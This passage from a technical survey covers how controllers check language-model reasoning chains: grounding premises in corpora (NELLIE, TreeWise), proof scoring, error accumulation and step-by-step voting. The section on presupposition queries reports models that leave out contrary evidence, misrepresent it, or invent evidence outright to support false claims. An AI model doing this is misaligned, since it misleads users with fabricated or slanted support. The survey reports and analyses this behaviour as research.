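It was worse at picking out the relevant axioms that remained, and this ability declined by up to 38% as more axioms went missing. Irrelevant axioms made selection harder even when nothing was missing. The axioms that o4-mini selected overlapped with the right ones by 99% when there was one irrelevant axiom for each necessary one, but by only 79% when there were twenty. With twenty, the model also failed more often to produce a usable answer. The result on detecting gaps comes from one 2025 model and one subject, so it doesn't show how well a model would notice a gap in a large, untidy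 store of facts.

Detecting a gap is also easier than filling it well. Salimi and colleagues found a similar difference between choosing an explanation and producing one. On a medical dataset, the best model placed the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7% of the time when ranking a supplied list, and 63.0% of the time when generating the diagnoses itself.

### Four safeguards compared

Suppose the hospital's store contains the rule about steel objects and the fact that a visitor's badge is plastic. The system is looking for a premise that would prove the badge must stay out of the scanner room, even though the badge is allowed in.

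| Proposed premise | Round-trip check | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| The badge has a photograph on it. | Fails | Passes |
| The badge is made of steel. | Passes | Fails, if the store also says that plastic is not steel |
| Plastic objects must stay out of the scanner room. | Passes | Passes |

The two checks catch different errors, so it makes sense to use both. A round trip tests whether the argument works with the premise added, and a consistency check tests whether the premise fits with everything else. The invented rule about plastic passes both checks, and it would let the system keep out almost anything.

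Labelling each premise with its source would show that this rule came from the model and not from the hospital. A label's reliability depends on how the system assigns it. Creswell and Shanahan's labels are reliable because a program inserts the stored sentence unchanged. *VeriCoT* restates the source in its premises, and the judge found that 4% to 13% of those attributed to the context were not properly grounded in it. Even a correct label shows only where a premise came from. Checking whether a recalled premise is true requires a separate test, such as Entailer's self-querying or a search for support in a trusted text.

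A system can also return "unknown" instead of filling the gap. Of the four options, only this one prevents a false premise from entering the proof, provided the system notices the gap, but it can withhold many correct answers. If the tax-law system had withheld every answer whose chain failed the check, it would have withheld 85% of its answers, and about four-fifths of the withheld answers were right.

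A less drastic option is for the controller to name the missing premise and ask about it, as MYCIN did with physicians. The visitor can usually use a fridge magnet to find out whether a paperclip is steel.

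## Checking the model's premises against a body of text

A controller can also test a recalled premise by looking for support in a trusted text. Requiring this support is called grounding. In NELLIE, the Prolog-based system that chains backward, a language model proposes ways to break a hypothesis into two simpler statements, and every branch of the proof must end in a fact from a corpus or from the question itself. The main corpus is WorldTree, a handmade collection of about 9,000 statements of elementary science, such as "a stick is a kind of object".

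NELLIE's model, like Entailer's, could write "Animals have six legs" and score it as true, but the proof would fail unless the search found a corpus fact that seemed to imply that premise.

### Three proof rules

Like Entailer, NELLIE turns each answer option into a hypothesis $h$. It tries to prove it with three rules, where $f$ is a corpus fact and $p$ is a statement the model writes:

1. Find a fact that implies the hypothesis, $f \vdash h$. This completes the branch.
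2. If there is no such fact, have the model write two premises that together imply the hypothesis, $p_1, p_2 \vdash h$. Both then need proofs of their own.
3. Alternatively, take one premise from the corpus and have the model write only the other, $f, p \vdash h$. Only $p$ then needs a proof.

One proof in Weir and colleagues' paper starts from the hypothesis that friction between two sticks makes them hotter. The corpus contains the fact that friction causes an object's temperature to increase, so the remaining step is to prove that friction is the force between two sticks moved against each other. That claim splits into two statements. The first, that friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other, is in the corpus. The second, "Sticks are objects", follows from the corpus fact "a stick is a kind of object", which completes the proof.

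Some premises are specific to the question, so no science corpus would contain them. One question begins with the fact that a snowshoe hare's fur is brown in summer and white in winter, and ends by asking how shedding fur helps the hare. NELLIE therefore treats everything before a question's last sentence as an additional fact.

The search continues for up to 180 seconds per answer option, with proofs up to five levels deep. NELLIE chooses the option with the highest-scoring proof. If it finds no proof for any option, it gives no answer, which counts as wrong.

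### Retrieval, filters and steering

Comparing a hypothesis with all 9,000 facts would be slow, so a retrieval model first picks 15 candidates. It represents each sentence as a vector, and Weir and colleagues trained it to place a hypothesis close to the facts that support it. Two entailment models then check each candidate, and the controller keeps only facts that both accept. A similar pair of models checks whether two premises together imply a hypothesis. The entailment models reject anything they score below 0.7.

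NELLIE also keeps Entailer's self-querying and drops a pair of premises if the model scores either one below 0.5 for truth. Even a fact from the corpus therefore can't serve as a premise under rule 3 if the model scores it as false.

Most hypotheses have many good arguments for them, but few of those arguments use only statements that the corpus supports. NELLIE steers the model towards those few in two ways. Rule 3 starts from a retrieved fact, and the other method uses sentence templates. WorldTree's facts are rows in 81 tables, and facts in the same table have similar wording, such as "… is a kind of …" or "… is used for …". The controller finds the ten training questions most similar to the hypothesis, looks up which tables their explanations used, and has the model write a first premise in the wording of one of those tables.

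To break down each hypothesis, NELLIE samples about 40 pairs of premises freely, 40 using templates and 40 starting from retrieved facts. Removing the templates lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points, and removing the retrieved facts lowered it by 3 to 4.

### Weak unification

Weak unification relaxes Prolog's exact matching by letting any two symbols match, with a score for how well they do. Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019), in *NLProlog*, applied this to text by representing phrases as vectors $e(s)$ and scoring the angle between them:

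$$s_1 \sim s_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(e(s_1), e(s_2))\bigr).$$

The phrase "is located in" can then match "lies in". But this score is the same in both directions, whereas implication is not. "A penguin is in the garden" implies "A bird is in the garden", but not the reverse. NELLIE therefore uses an entailment model's confidence that the corpus fact implies the hypothesis.

A confident model can still be wrong, as in two of NELLIE's proofs. One concludes that cutting wood with a saw requires light. One of its premises is "Saw requires light", which the system matched to the corpus fact "seeing requires light", apparently confusing the tool with the past tense of "see". The other proof supports the false statement that temperature decreases when heat is applied. It relies on a fact about an object that gives heat away, but the statement is about an object that receives heat.

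A conclusion can also be false when its premises match the text perfectly. NELLIE inferred that sound can travel only through solids because solids are made of matter and sound travels only through matter. Both premises are true, but liquids and gases are also matter. Grounding checks only the premises, so it can miss a bad inference from them.

Weir and colleagues read 50 of NELLIE's proofs for correct answers and found 39 of them fully acceptable. Most of the others had one incomplete step. In the 136 wrong answers they examined, the most common problem was that NELLIE had found no proof of the right option. Looser matching would find more of these proofs but would also accept more bad ones. An off-the-shelf entailment model accepted too many false matches to be useful.

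*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a newer proof search that limits which matches the system may try. A language model gives each element of a formula a broad type, such as "person". When exact matching fails, the search looks for a plausible link between elements of compatible types. In one example, it links "Harry is smarter" to "Harry is smarter than before". Types might stop a tool from matching an act of seeing, but they can't determine whether Harry is smarter than he was or than someone else.

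### Minimum, product and average

NELLIE scores each inference in a proof and each match to a fact. The score of the whole proof is the lowest of these, $\min_i s_i$, whereas Entailer multiplies its scores.

The choice can determine which answer is selected. If each inference has two premises, a proof that ends in two matched facts has three scores, and one that ends in four has seven. The scores in the table are invented.

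| Proof | Scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Long | Seven of 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Long, with one bad match | Six of 0.95, one of 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.83 |

Scoring a proof by the minimum of its step scores favours long proofs over short ones, because an extra step lowers the score only if it is weaker than every step before it. A wrong answer can therefore be chosen because of a long series of fairly plausible steps. The product favours short proofs, since every step that scores below 1 lowers the result, including steps that a correct proof needs only because the corpus states its facts in small pieces.

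Sanders and Van Durme (2025) encountered this problem in *Bonsai*, which scores the statements at the ends of a proof's branches. Multiplying the scores penalised answers that needed more statements. Averaging them avoided this but did not penalise a very unlikely statement enough, as the last row of the table shows.

Neither the minimum nor the product can rise as a proof gets longer, so once the controller has a complete proof that scores 0.80, it can abandon any unfinished proof that has fallen below 0.80. Weber and colleagues found this pruning crucial for making their search fast enough.

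### Accuracy and cost

Weir and colleagues compared NELLIE with Entailer on multiple-choice questions from EntailmentBank and WorldTree. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Entailer to match the size of NELLIE's main model.

| System | EntailmentBank | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|
| NELLIE (3 billion parameters) | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer (3 billion), up to three levels | 48.7% | 45.2% |
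| Entailer (3 billion), one level | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer (11 billion), up to three levels | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Entailer (11 billion), one level | 71.1% | 74.1% |

NELLIE beat the three-level version of the smaller Entailer by 23 and 26 points and came within three points of the larger one. Its lead over the smaller model can't be credited to grounding alone, because NELLIE also had more training data and several separate entailment models. The smaller Entailer did better on EntailmentBank with one level than with three, so part of NELLIE's lead comes from how badly that model handled longer proofs. The safer conclusion is that requiring support from a corpus did not prevent a small model from reaching competitive accuracy.

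Accuracy also depends on the model that turns answer options into hypotheses. It fell by more than 10 points when Weir and colleagues replaced that model with another language model, GPT-J. This was largely because GPT-J tended to write true statements even for wrong options, so a sound proof could support a wrong answer.

Grounding makes the search much larger. Entailer tries at most a couple of dozen ways to break down hypotheses, while NELLIE has to try hundreds or thousands to find one that the corpus fully supports. At 180 seconds per option, a four-option question can take up to 12 minutes.

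### What counts as a good decomposition

The entailment filters need examples of good and bad steps, but people disagree about which steps are good. Earlier projects gave annotators little guidance beyond asking whether the reasoning went wrong. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, replaced this question with criteria from informal logic, the study of everyday argument. Under these criteria, a good argument has premises that are relevant, acceptable and sufficient to make its conclusion reasonable to believe.

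They rated about 1,000 proposed steps from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether each premise was relevant and whether it repeated another. For science questions, they also rated whether each premise was true. They then gave each step an overall score for sufficiency, guided by more than 30 written conditions, and a step needed at least 4 to pass. One rejected step concludes that erosion best explains why the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that the canyon's changes include becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but they don't show that erosion caused the widening.

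Only 27% of the steps passed, although GPT-4 and ChatGPT had written them. At least one premise was irrelevant in 49% of the steps. Pairs of annotators agreed 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53, compared with 0.34 and 0.31 in those datasets. Some of the improvement may be because all four annotators were on the research team and had worked out the conditions together.

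These labels assess a step's premises as well as its validity. A step whose conclusion follows from its premises still gets a 3 and fails if one premise is false. A repeated premise also lowers the score, though it can't make an argument invalid. This suits a search, where false or repeated premises waste time, but it makes models that judge only validity look worse than they are. On the science questions, 33% of the steps that one of NELLIE's filters accepted met the new standard. Some of the rest may have been valid steps from false premises.

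Models also fill in missing premises without indicating it. *InteGround* (Cheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell when a set of facts was enough to support a statement. The study took complete sets from EntailmentBank and other sources, then removed some of the facts. It compared general-purpose language models with smaller models trained to judge entailment. The table gives the share of EntailmentBank sets that each model classified correctly.

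| Model | Complete sets | Incomplete sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 67.9% |
| Specialised entailment model | 76.8% | 83.5% |

GPT-4o accepted about two-thirds of the incomplete sets, probably because it could recall the missing facts. A checker like this could accept the paperclip argument without its recalled premise, and the controller would then not be able to check that premise.

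But some of these acceptances are reasonable. For example, one of the facts behind the statement that the northern hemisphere gets the most sunlight in summer is that the northern hemisphere is a hemisphere of the Earth, and few people would reject the argument without that fact. The specialised model is stricter, but it also rejected 23% of the complete sets, and 54% of the complete sets in another dataset that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia.

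### TreeWise

Weir and colleagues used their criteria to build TreeWise, a successor to NELLIE that can search ordinary text such as Wikipedia. NELLIE's rule 3 assumes a corpus of short facts, each of which can serve as a premise. A Wikipedia passage is usually too long for that, so TreeWise first chains forward, using a language model to draw short conclusions from the passages it retrieves. It then uses these conclusions when breaking down the hypothesis. It also allows more than two premises per step, and it recognises paraphrases so that it doesn't try to prove the same statement twice.

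GPT-4 is too slow and expensive to check every step of such a search, so Weir and colleagues had it label about 24,000 steps for each of two kinds of question, using the new criteria, and trained smaller models on the labels. On the science questions, 68% of the steps that the best small model accepted were good, compared with 55% for GPT-4 with worked examples. However, the small model found only 57% of the good steps, compared with 90% for GPT-4. This is a sensible compromise for a search that generates many alternatives, because it may find a substitute for a good step that was rejected, and accepting a bad step can lead to a long and useless branch.

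| Questions and corpus | Accuracy, ordinary filters | Accuracy, new filters |
|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, with WorldTree | 72.8% | 79.2% |
| EntailmentBank, with Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| HotpotQA, with Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The new filters raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points in all three tests. They also raised a measure of proof quality by about 3 to 4 points, but that gain is weaker evidence because GPT-4 scored the proofs and the filters were trained on GPT-4's judgements.

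### Coverage and grounding

A grounded system can answer only what its corpus helps to prove. Weir and colleagues tested NELLIE on OBQA, whose questions typically need both a common fact and a scientific one, as in the suit of armor example. WorldTree lacks many of the common facts. Adding them to the corpus raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points without retraining. This was a favourable test because the added collection included a fact chosen for each question, which few real users would have.

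A larger corpus doesn't necessarily contain more of the facts a proof needs. TreeWise scored six points lower on EntailmentBank's questions with Wikipedia than with WorldTree, a much smaller corpus written for such questions. Proving that a dropped pencil will fall requires facts about gravity and also the fact that a pencil is denser than air, which an encyclopedia may never state. If the corpus does contain the fact, a better search can help find it. Cheng and colleagues used a model to generate possible missing premises, which then served as search queries. This was the most promising of their search strategies, and a false premise does little harm if only the retrieved text can support the proof.

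Sanders and Van Durme instead relax the requirement for proof. Their system, Bonsai, breaks a claim into parts and retrieves evidence for each. A language model then estimates how likely each part is to be true, updating its estimate with one piece of evidence at a time. With WorldTree as the corpus, Bonsai answered 87.7% of a sample of EntailmentBank questions correctly by multiplying these estimates. It used GPT-4o, a stronger model than TreeWise's, so the difference in accuracy doesn't come only from the looser standard. Sanders and Van Durme acknowledge that Bonsai gives up the systematic proof of entailment that TreeWise aims for.

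Accuracy rose to 95.6% when GPT-4o picked the answer after receiving the parts and their scores. But GPT-4o scored 96.0% without a corpus on the wider set of school science questions that EntailmentBank comes from, so it may be answering partly from memory when it makes the final choice.

Adding the model's own knowledge to the corpus can also increase coverage. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, had GPT-4 write 20,561 general school-science facts that would help to answer a set of training questions. With Wikipedia alone, TreeWise could prove 84% of the correct answers to new questions and chose the right option 69.2% of the time. With the added facts, the figures were 92% and 78%. Even then, TreeWise could prove the correct answer but chose a wrong one on about 14% of questions, so better coverage does not solve the problem of choosing between proofs.

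These additions also change what grounding means, because three-quarters of the facts in the new proofs came from GPT-4. Most of the support was therefore knowledge that the model had recalled and written down in advance. People can check such a collection once and reuse it, which is easier than checking new premises for every question. Without that check, a false statement such as "Animals have six legs" could enter the corpus, and any later proof could cite it. In a medical version of the experiment, two senior medical students reviewed some of the facts, but rated how useful the facts were for an exam, not whether they were true.

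## How errors accumulate along a chain

A chain is sound only if every inference in it is valid and every starting premise is true, so each extra part is another chance to fail. Suppose a chain has $n$ inference steps, each valid with probability $p$, and uses $k$ recalled premises, each true with probability $q$. Assume that the given premises are true and that no error makes another more or less likely. The probabilities then multiply:

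$$P(\text{sound}) = p^n q^k.$$

If errors are independent and each of five steps is correct with probability 0.95, the probability that all five are correct is $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. If the chain also needs five recalled premises, each correct with probability 0.90, the probability that everything is correct falls to $0.77 \times 0.59 \approx 0.46$. The chain is then more likely than not to be unsound, even though each part is right at least nine times in ten.

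One can also ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success falls to some level $s$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the answer for a chain with no recalled premises:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless chain falls to one half after 13 or 14 steps. At 99% it takes 69 steps, and at 99.9% it takes 693. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it allows chains ten times as long.

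Recalled premises take away most of this benefit. If every step needs one new recalled premise, each correct with probability 0.90, then $pq$ replaces $p$ in the formula, and a chain with 95% accurate steps falls to even odds of being correct after four or five steps. Raising step accuracy to 99.9% extends this only to six or seven.

### What the formula leaves out

An unsound chain can still end on a true answer. If unsound chains answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, the system above answers $0.46 + 0.54 \times 0.5 = 73\%$ of questions correctly, though only 46% of its chains are sound. The share of correct answers backed by sound reasoning can be much lower than in this example. Kazemi and colleagues found correct proofs behind only 28% of PaLM's correct answers.

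Errors also tend to occur together. A model that is wrong about which materials are magnetic may recall several false premises for one question and none for the next. In the extreme case, where the five recalled premises are either all true or all false, the chance that they are all true is 0.90 instead of 0.59. The average number of false premises is the same, but they fall in fewer chains. When errors cluster, the formula therefore underestimates the chance that a single chain's premises are all true.

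An accuracy estimate for a single chain can be too optimistic for a system that searches through many proofs and keeps the one with the highest score. A proof can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and picking the top score favours both kinds. Every proof of a false hypothesis is unsound, so any high score for one is a mistake. Suppose the scorer makes this mistake on one unsound proof in a hundred, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one proof of a false hypothesis gets a high score is $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 6%, among six proofs, and about 70% among 120.

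A larger search finds more sound proofs of true hypotheses, but also more overrated proofs of false ones. A score of 0.9 for the best of 120 proofs is weaker evidence than the same score for the only proof the system tried. This holds whether the system multiplies the step scores, as Entailer does, or takes the lowest, as NELLIE does. Rescoring the winning proof with a different checker would help, provided that checker does not make the same mistakes.

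### Voting on each step

A controller can reduce random errors by asking for the same step several times and taking the most common result. With three independent votes, the majority is right if at least two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

Taking a majority vote over three calls at each step raises the probability that a step is valid from 0.95 to 0.993. The probability that all five steps are valid rises from 0.77 to 0.96, with three times as many calls. Running the whole five-step chain three times and voting only on the final result takes the same number of calls, but the result is correct with a probability of only about 0.87 if the wrong chains agree. Voting at every step works better because it removes an error before later steps can use it.

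Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a more efficient rule. The controller keeps sampling until one result is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong alternative, the right result wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If each vote is correct with probability $p = 0.95$ and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the step is correct with probability 0.99985 and takes 3.3 votes on average. Most steps end after three matching votes, so the controller makes extra calls only where the samples differ. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the number of calls manageable even in very long chains.

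### A false belief that every sample shares

Both calculations assume that the votes are independent, but votes on a recalled premise often aren't. If a model has learned that a whale is a fish, it will probably give that answer in all three samples. The unanimous vote will then make the false premise look better supported.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a simple model of nine voters. Some cases put all the voters into a "shared-failure" state, in which each has a different error rate from usual. Let $c$ be the probability of that state, $r$ the error rate in it and $e$ the error rate otherwise. If $B(x)$ is the chance that most votes are wrong when each is wrong with probability $x$, then

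$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = (1-c)\,B(e) + c\,B(r).$$

With the invented values $c = 0.08$, $r = 0.9$ and $e = 0.03$, a single voter is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of nine is wrong 8% of the time. If voters erred at the same rate but independently, the majority would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

Collecting more votes can't bring the majority's error rate below $c$, even though $B(r)$ approaches 1 as the number of votes grows when $r$ is above one half. In this example, a chain with five recalled premises and flawless inference would be sound only about 66% of the time, however many votes the controller collected. Getting the error rate below $c$ requires a source that doesn't share the mistake, such as a trusted text, a person, or a model with different training.

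### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Their system, MAKER, made separate calls for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position.

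The strategy determined every move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. When it answered briefly, it made about one error in a thousand moves, so a run without voting would contain roughly a thousand errors. At that rate, the voting formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect solution with a required lead of two, and 99.9% with a lead of three. They required a lead of three, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error.

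MAKER also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in ten of the overlong responses was wrong. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been higher than independent errors would produce. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, and in the wrong answers the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one.

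The experiment is good evidence that voting can remove random slips, but much weaker evidence about chains of reasoning from facts. It involved no recalled premises and no choice of what to infer next, and the current position contained everything needed for the next call. Meyerson and colleagues say that a short program could solve the puzzle and that they were testing only execution.

Votes are also harder to count when the samples are inferences written in English than when they are moves, which can be compared exactly. Two samples can word the same inference differently, or draw different conclusions that both follow. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to group answers with the same meaning, but the model could group them incorrectly.

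In a smaller experiment on multiplication, the model decided how to split up each problem and also solved the parts, with votes on both. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to a controller that has to find its own steps, but the answers are still numbers.

### Steps that go wrong every time

The same kind of voting failed on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, again put the strategy in the prompt and made separate calls for each move. Even with voting, this approach failed with OpenAI's o4-mini beyond 11 pieces a side, or 143 moves.

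o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. In those cases, it usually chose the right move but miscopied the board, leaving out a piece from a long row of identical ones. When the wrong answer is the more common one, extra votes make it more likely to win.

A high average accuracy can hide a step that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model is perfect on 194 moves of a 195-move puzzle and right 40% of the time on the last. Its average accuracy is 99.7%, and if every move were that reliable, the voting formula would predict almost certain success. But when an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the right answer wins the hard move only 23% of the time, so voting does worse than a single sample.

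Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to give the model a little more context. If the votes on a move disagree, the controller has the model work out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The controller then takes a vote among these longer runs on the current move. A hard move is often easier when the model reaches it in the middle of a run. With 13 pieces a side, this method solved the puzzle 76% of the time, but it never succeeded without combining runs from different starting points.

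Each attempt took about 7.0 million tokens, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the moves that are difficult for one model are largely different from those that are difficult for another, so a vote among several models might avoid some of these failures with fewer tokens.

### Earlier mistakes in the prompt

The chance that a step is correct can also change as a chain goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to execute the plan.

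Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost always right on the first turn when it answered without written reasoning. By turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the model's answers wrong. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call "self-conditioning". Larger models stayed more accurate after a long record of correct answers, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy.

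Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a flawless chain, because a flawless chain has no earlier errors to condition on. That chance is the product of each step's accuracy given that all the previous steps were right. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes further mistakes more likely and recovery less likely.

Removing old turns from the prompt reduced the effect. Selection-Inference's short inference prompts should have a similar advantage, although they can still include a bad conclusion from an earlier step.

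Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Even the largest open models could do no more than six without it. When they reasoned first, GPT-5 reached 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do more.

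Majority voting did not make up for a lack of written reasoning. Sinha and colleagues sampled many short answers from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using as many tokens in total as one chain of thought. The vote was only slightly better than a single short answer and much worse than the chain of thought.

Other evidence fits the simple formula better. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested several tasks with the algorithm in the prompt, including a Tower of Hanoi with randomly labelled disks. As the tasks got longer, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Pushkin and Abbé also found that o4-mini's errors on the Tower of Hanoi were uniformly rare. How errors accumulate therefore depends on the task, and success on one puzzle does not reliably predict how well voting will work on another.

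### Small errors in recalled evidence

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) examined chains of thought that rely on recalled facts, rather than on supplied facts as in the puzzles. For each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, they wrote queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. Across the models, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

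Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3-32B had supported a false claim. They chose 30 for each model at each of the four strengths that presupposed the claim. They reported these figures:

- In 57% of the responses, the written reasoning expressed uncertainty.
- In 82% of "these instances", the model made small errors while gathering evidence, and the errors carried through later steps to a confident, wrong conclusion.
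- In 43%, the model selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence.
- In about 12%, it invented evidence outright, almost always when the query asked for an article or report.

Taken literally, "these instances" are the responses that expressed uncertainty, so the 82% covers about 112 of the 240 responses, or 47%. If the phrase refers to all 240, it covers about 197. Either way, the 82% is not an error rate, because the sample contained only wrong responses. The figures also can't be used to determine how often a small error in recalled evidence leads to a wrong answer. That would require counting such errors in correct responses too, including those where the model corrected the error.

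Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that errors in recalled evidence are harder for models to undo than errors in mathematics, where a contradiction can reveal a mistake.

A backward-chaining controller could also lead the model to invent evidence, because it prompts for premises that would support a hypothesis, and similar queries led to invented evidence most often. This is a reason to score premises in a separate call that doesn't mention the hypothesis, as Entailer does for its direct scores.

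### Controllers and models that reason at length

The early controllers made up for models that were poor at chaining inferences. Reasoning models can now try several approaches and revise their steps without a controller.

Language models can still write proofs that fail a strict check. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on tasks such as writing, checking and completing proofs. The models had to use simple formal notation so that a program could find the first real error in each proof. The problems have no everyday content and supply everything the proof requires, so the models have little use for recalled facts.

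On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. These models scored within four points of each other on MATH-500, a mathematics test graded only on final answers. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report very rapid progress, although no model had yet solved the hardest tasks.

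They also found that models often write a proof with a faulty step and then reject the same step when shown it on its own. This supports using a controller, because a separate call could catch an error the model missed while writing the proof.

The case against controllers is that one long generation may use the same computing power better. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one continuous generation with five ways of dividing the work between calls, giving each method the same number of reasoning tokens. In the sequential pipeline, one call plans the steps, others carry them out in order, and a last call combines the results. In the debate, two calls answer separately and criticise each other before another call decides. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on two sets of questions, in which every question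 needs several facts about the world.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | One generation | Sequential pipeline | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, the models could do hardly any useful reasoning. With more, a single generation did better on average than the sequential pipeline, and debate had nearly caught up with the single generation at 10,000 tokens. The token limits were not exact, but this probably didn't favour the single generation, which wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the pipeline in a sample from Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000.

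Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let $C$ be everything available to a single call and $M$ the messages that a pipeline derives from it. Anyone who has $C$ can produce $M$ and then do whatever the pipeline would have done with it, so the lowest possible error rate from $C$ can't be higher than the lowest from $M$:

$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M).$$

The argument assumes that the single call makes the best possible use of $C$, which a real model may not do. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words or word pieces in the context with random ones, the sequential pipeline did better than the single generation. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single generation's lead but didn't remove it.

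The inequality also no longer applies if the controller brings in new information, such as facts from NELLIE's corpus, and it concerns only the final answer. Withholding the question from the inference call, as Selection-Inference does, may reduce answer accuracy somewhat but can still produce a chain that is easier to trust.

Dividing the work can lose information that later steps need. In the hospital example, a call that receives only "Paperclips are made of steel" and the rule about steel objects will conclude that a ward paperclip must stay out of the scanner room, even if a notice elsewhere in the input says that the ward's paperclips are plastic. A single generation with the whole input might have detected the conflict.

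*The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measured such losses, mainly on mathematics problems. In its main example, a single call scored 79.5% and a strict pipeline only 15.0%. Restoring the context lost between calls raised the pipeline's score to 55.5%, recovering 63% of the difference. The median recovery was also 63% over 322 comparisons, but these included only cases where the single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points. The experiments show that losing context can greatly lower scores, but they did not hold computing power equal, so they do not show which method works better with the same amount of computing power.

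None of these pipelines checked inferences the way LogicTree or SymBa does, so the comparisons don't show whether a logical controller would help a current reasoning model. LogicTree beat two early reasoning models, but it made about 20 calls to GPT-4o per problem, and a reasoning model might have done better with a similar amount of computation. The case for a controller is strongest when a user needs to inspect the proof, when premises must come from an approved source, or when the chain is too long for one generation. When the question is short, the input is clean and only the answer matters, the evidence favours a single generation.

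The two methods can also work together, with a reasoning model writing the whole argument and a controller then checking each step, much as in *VeriCoT*. Suppose each of five steps is valid with probability 0.95, and the controller catches 80% of invalid steps without rejecting valid ones. About 82% of the chains will pass, and 95% of those will be valid, compared with 77% of all chains before the check. The check takes one extra call per step instead of a search.
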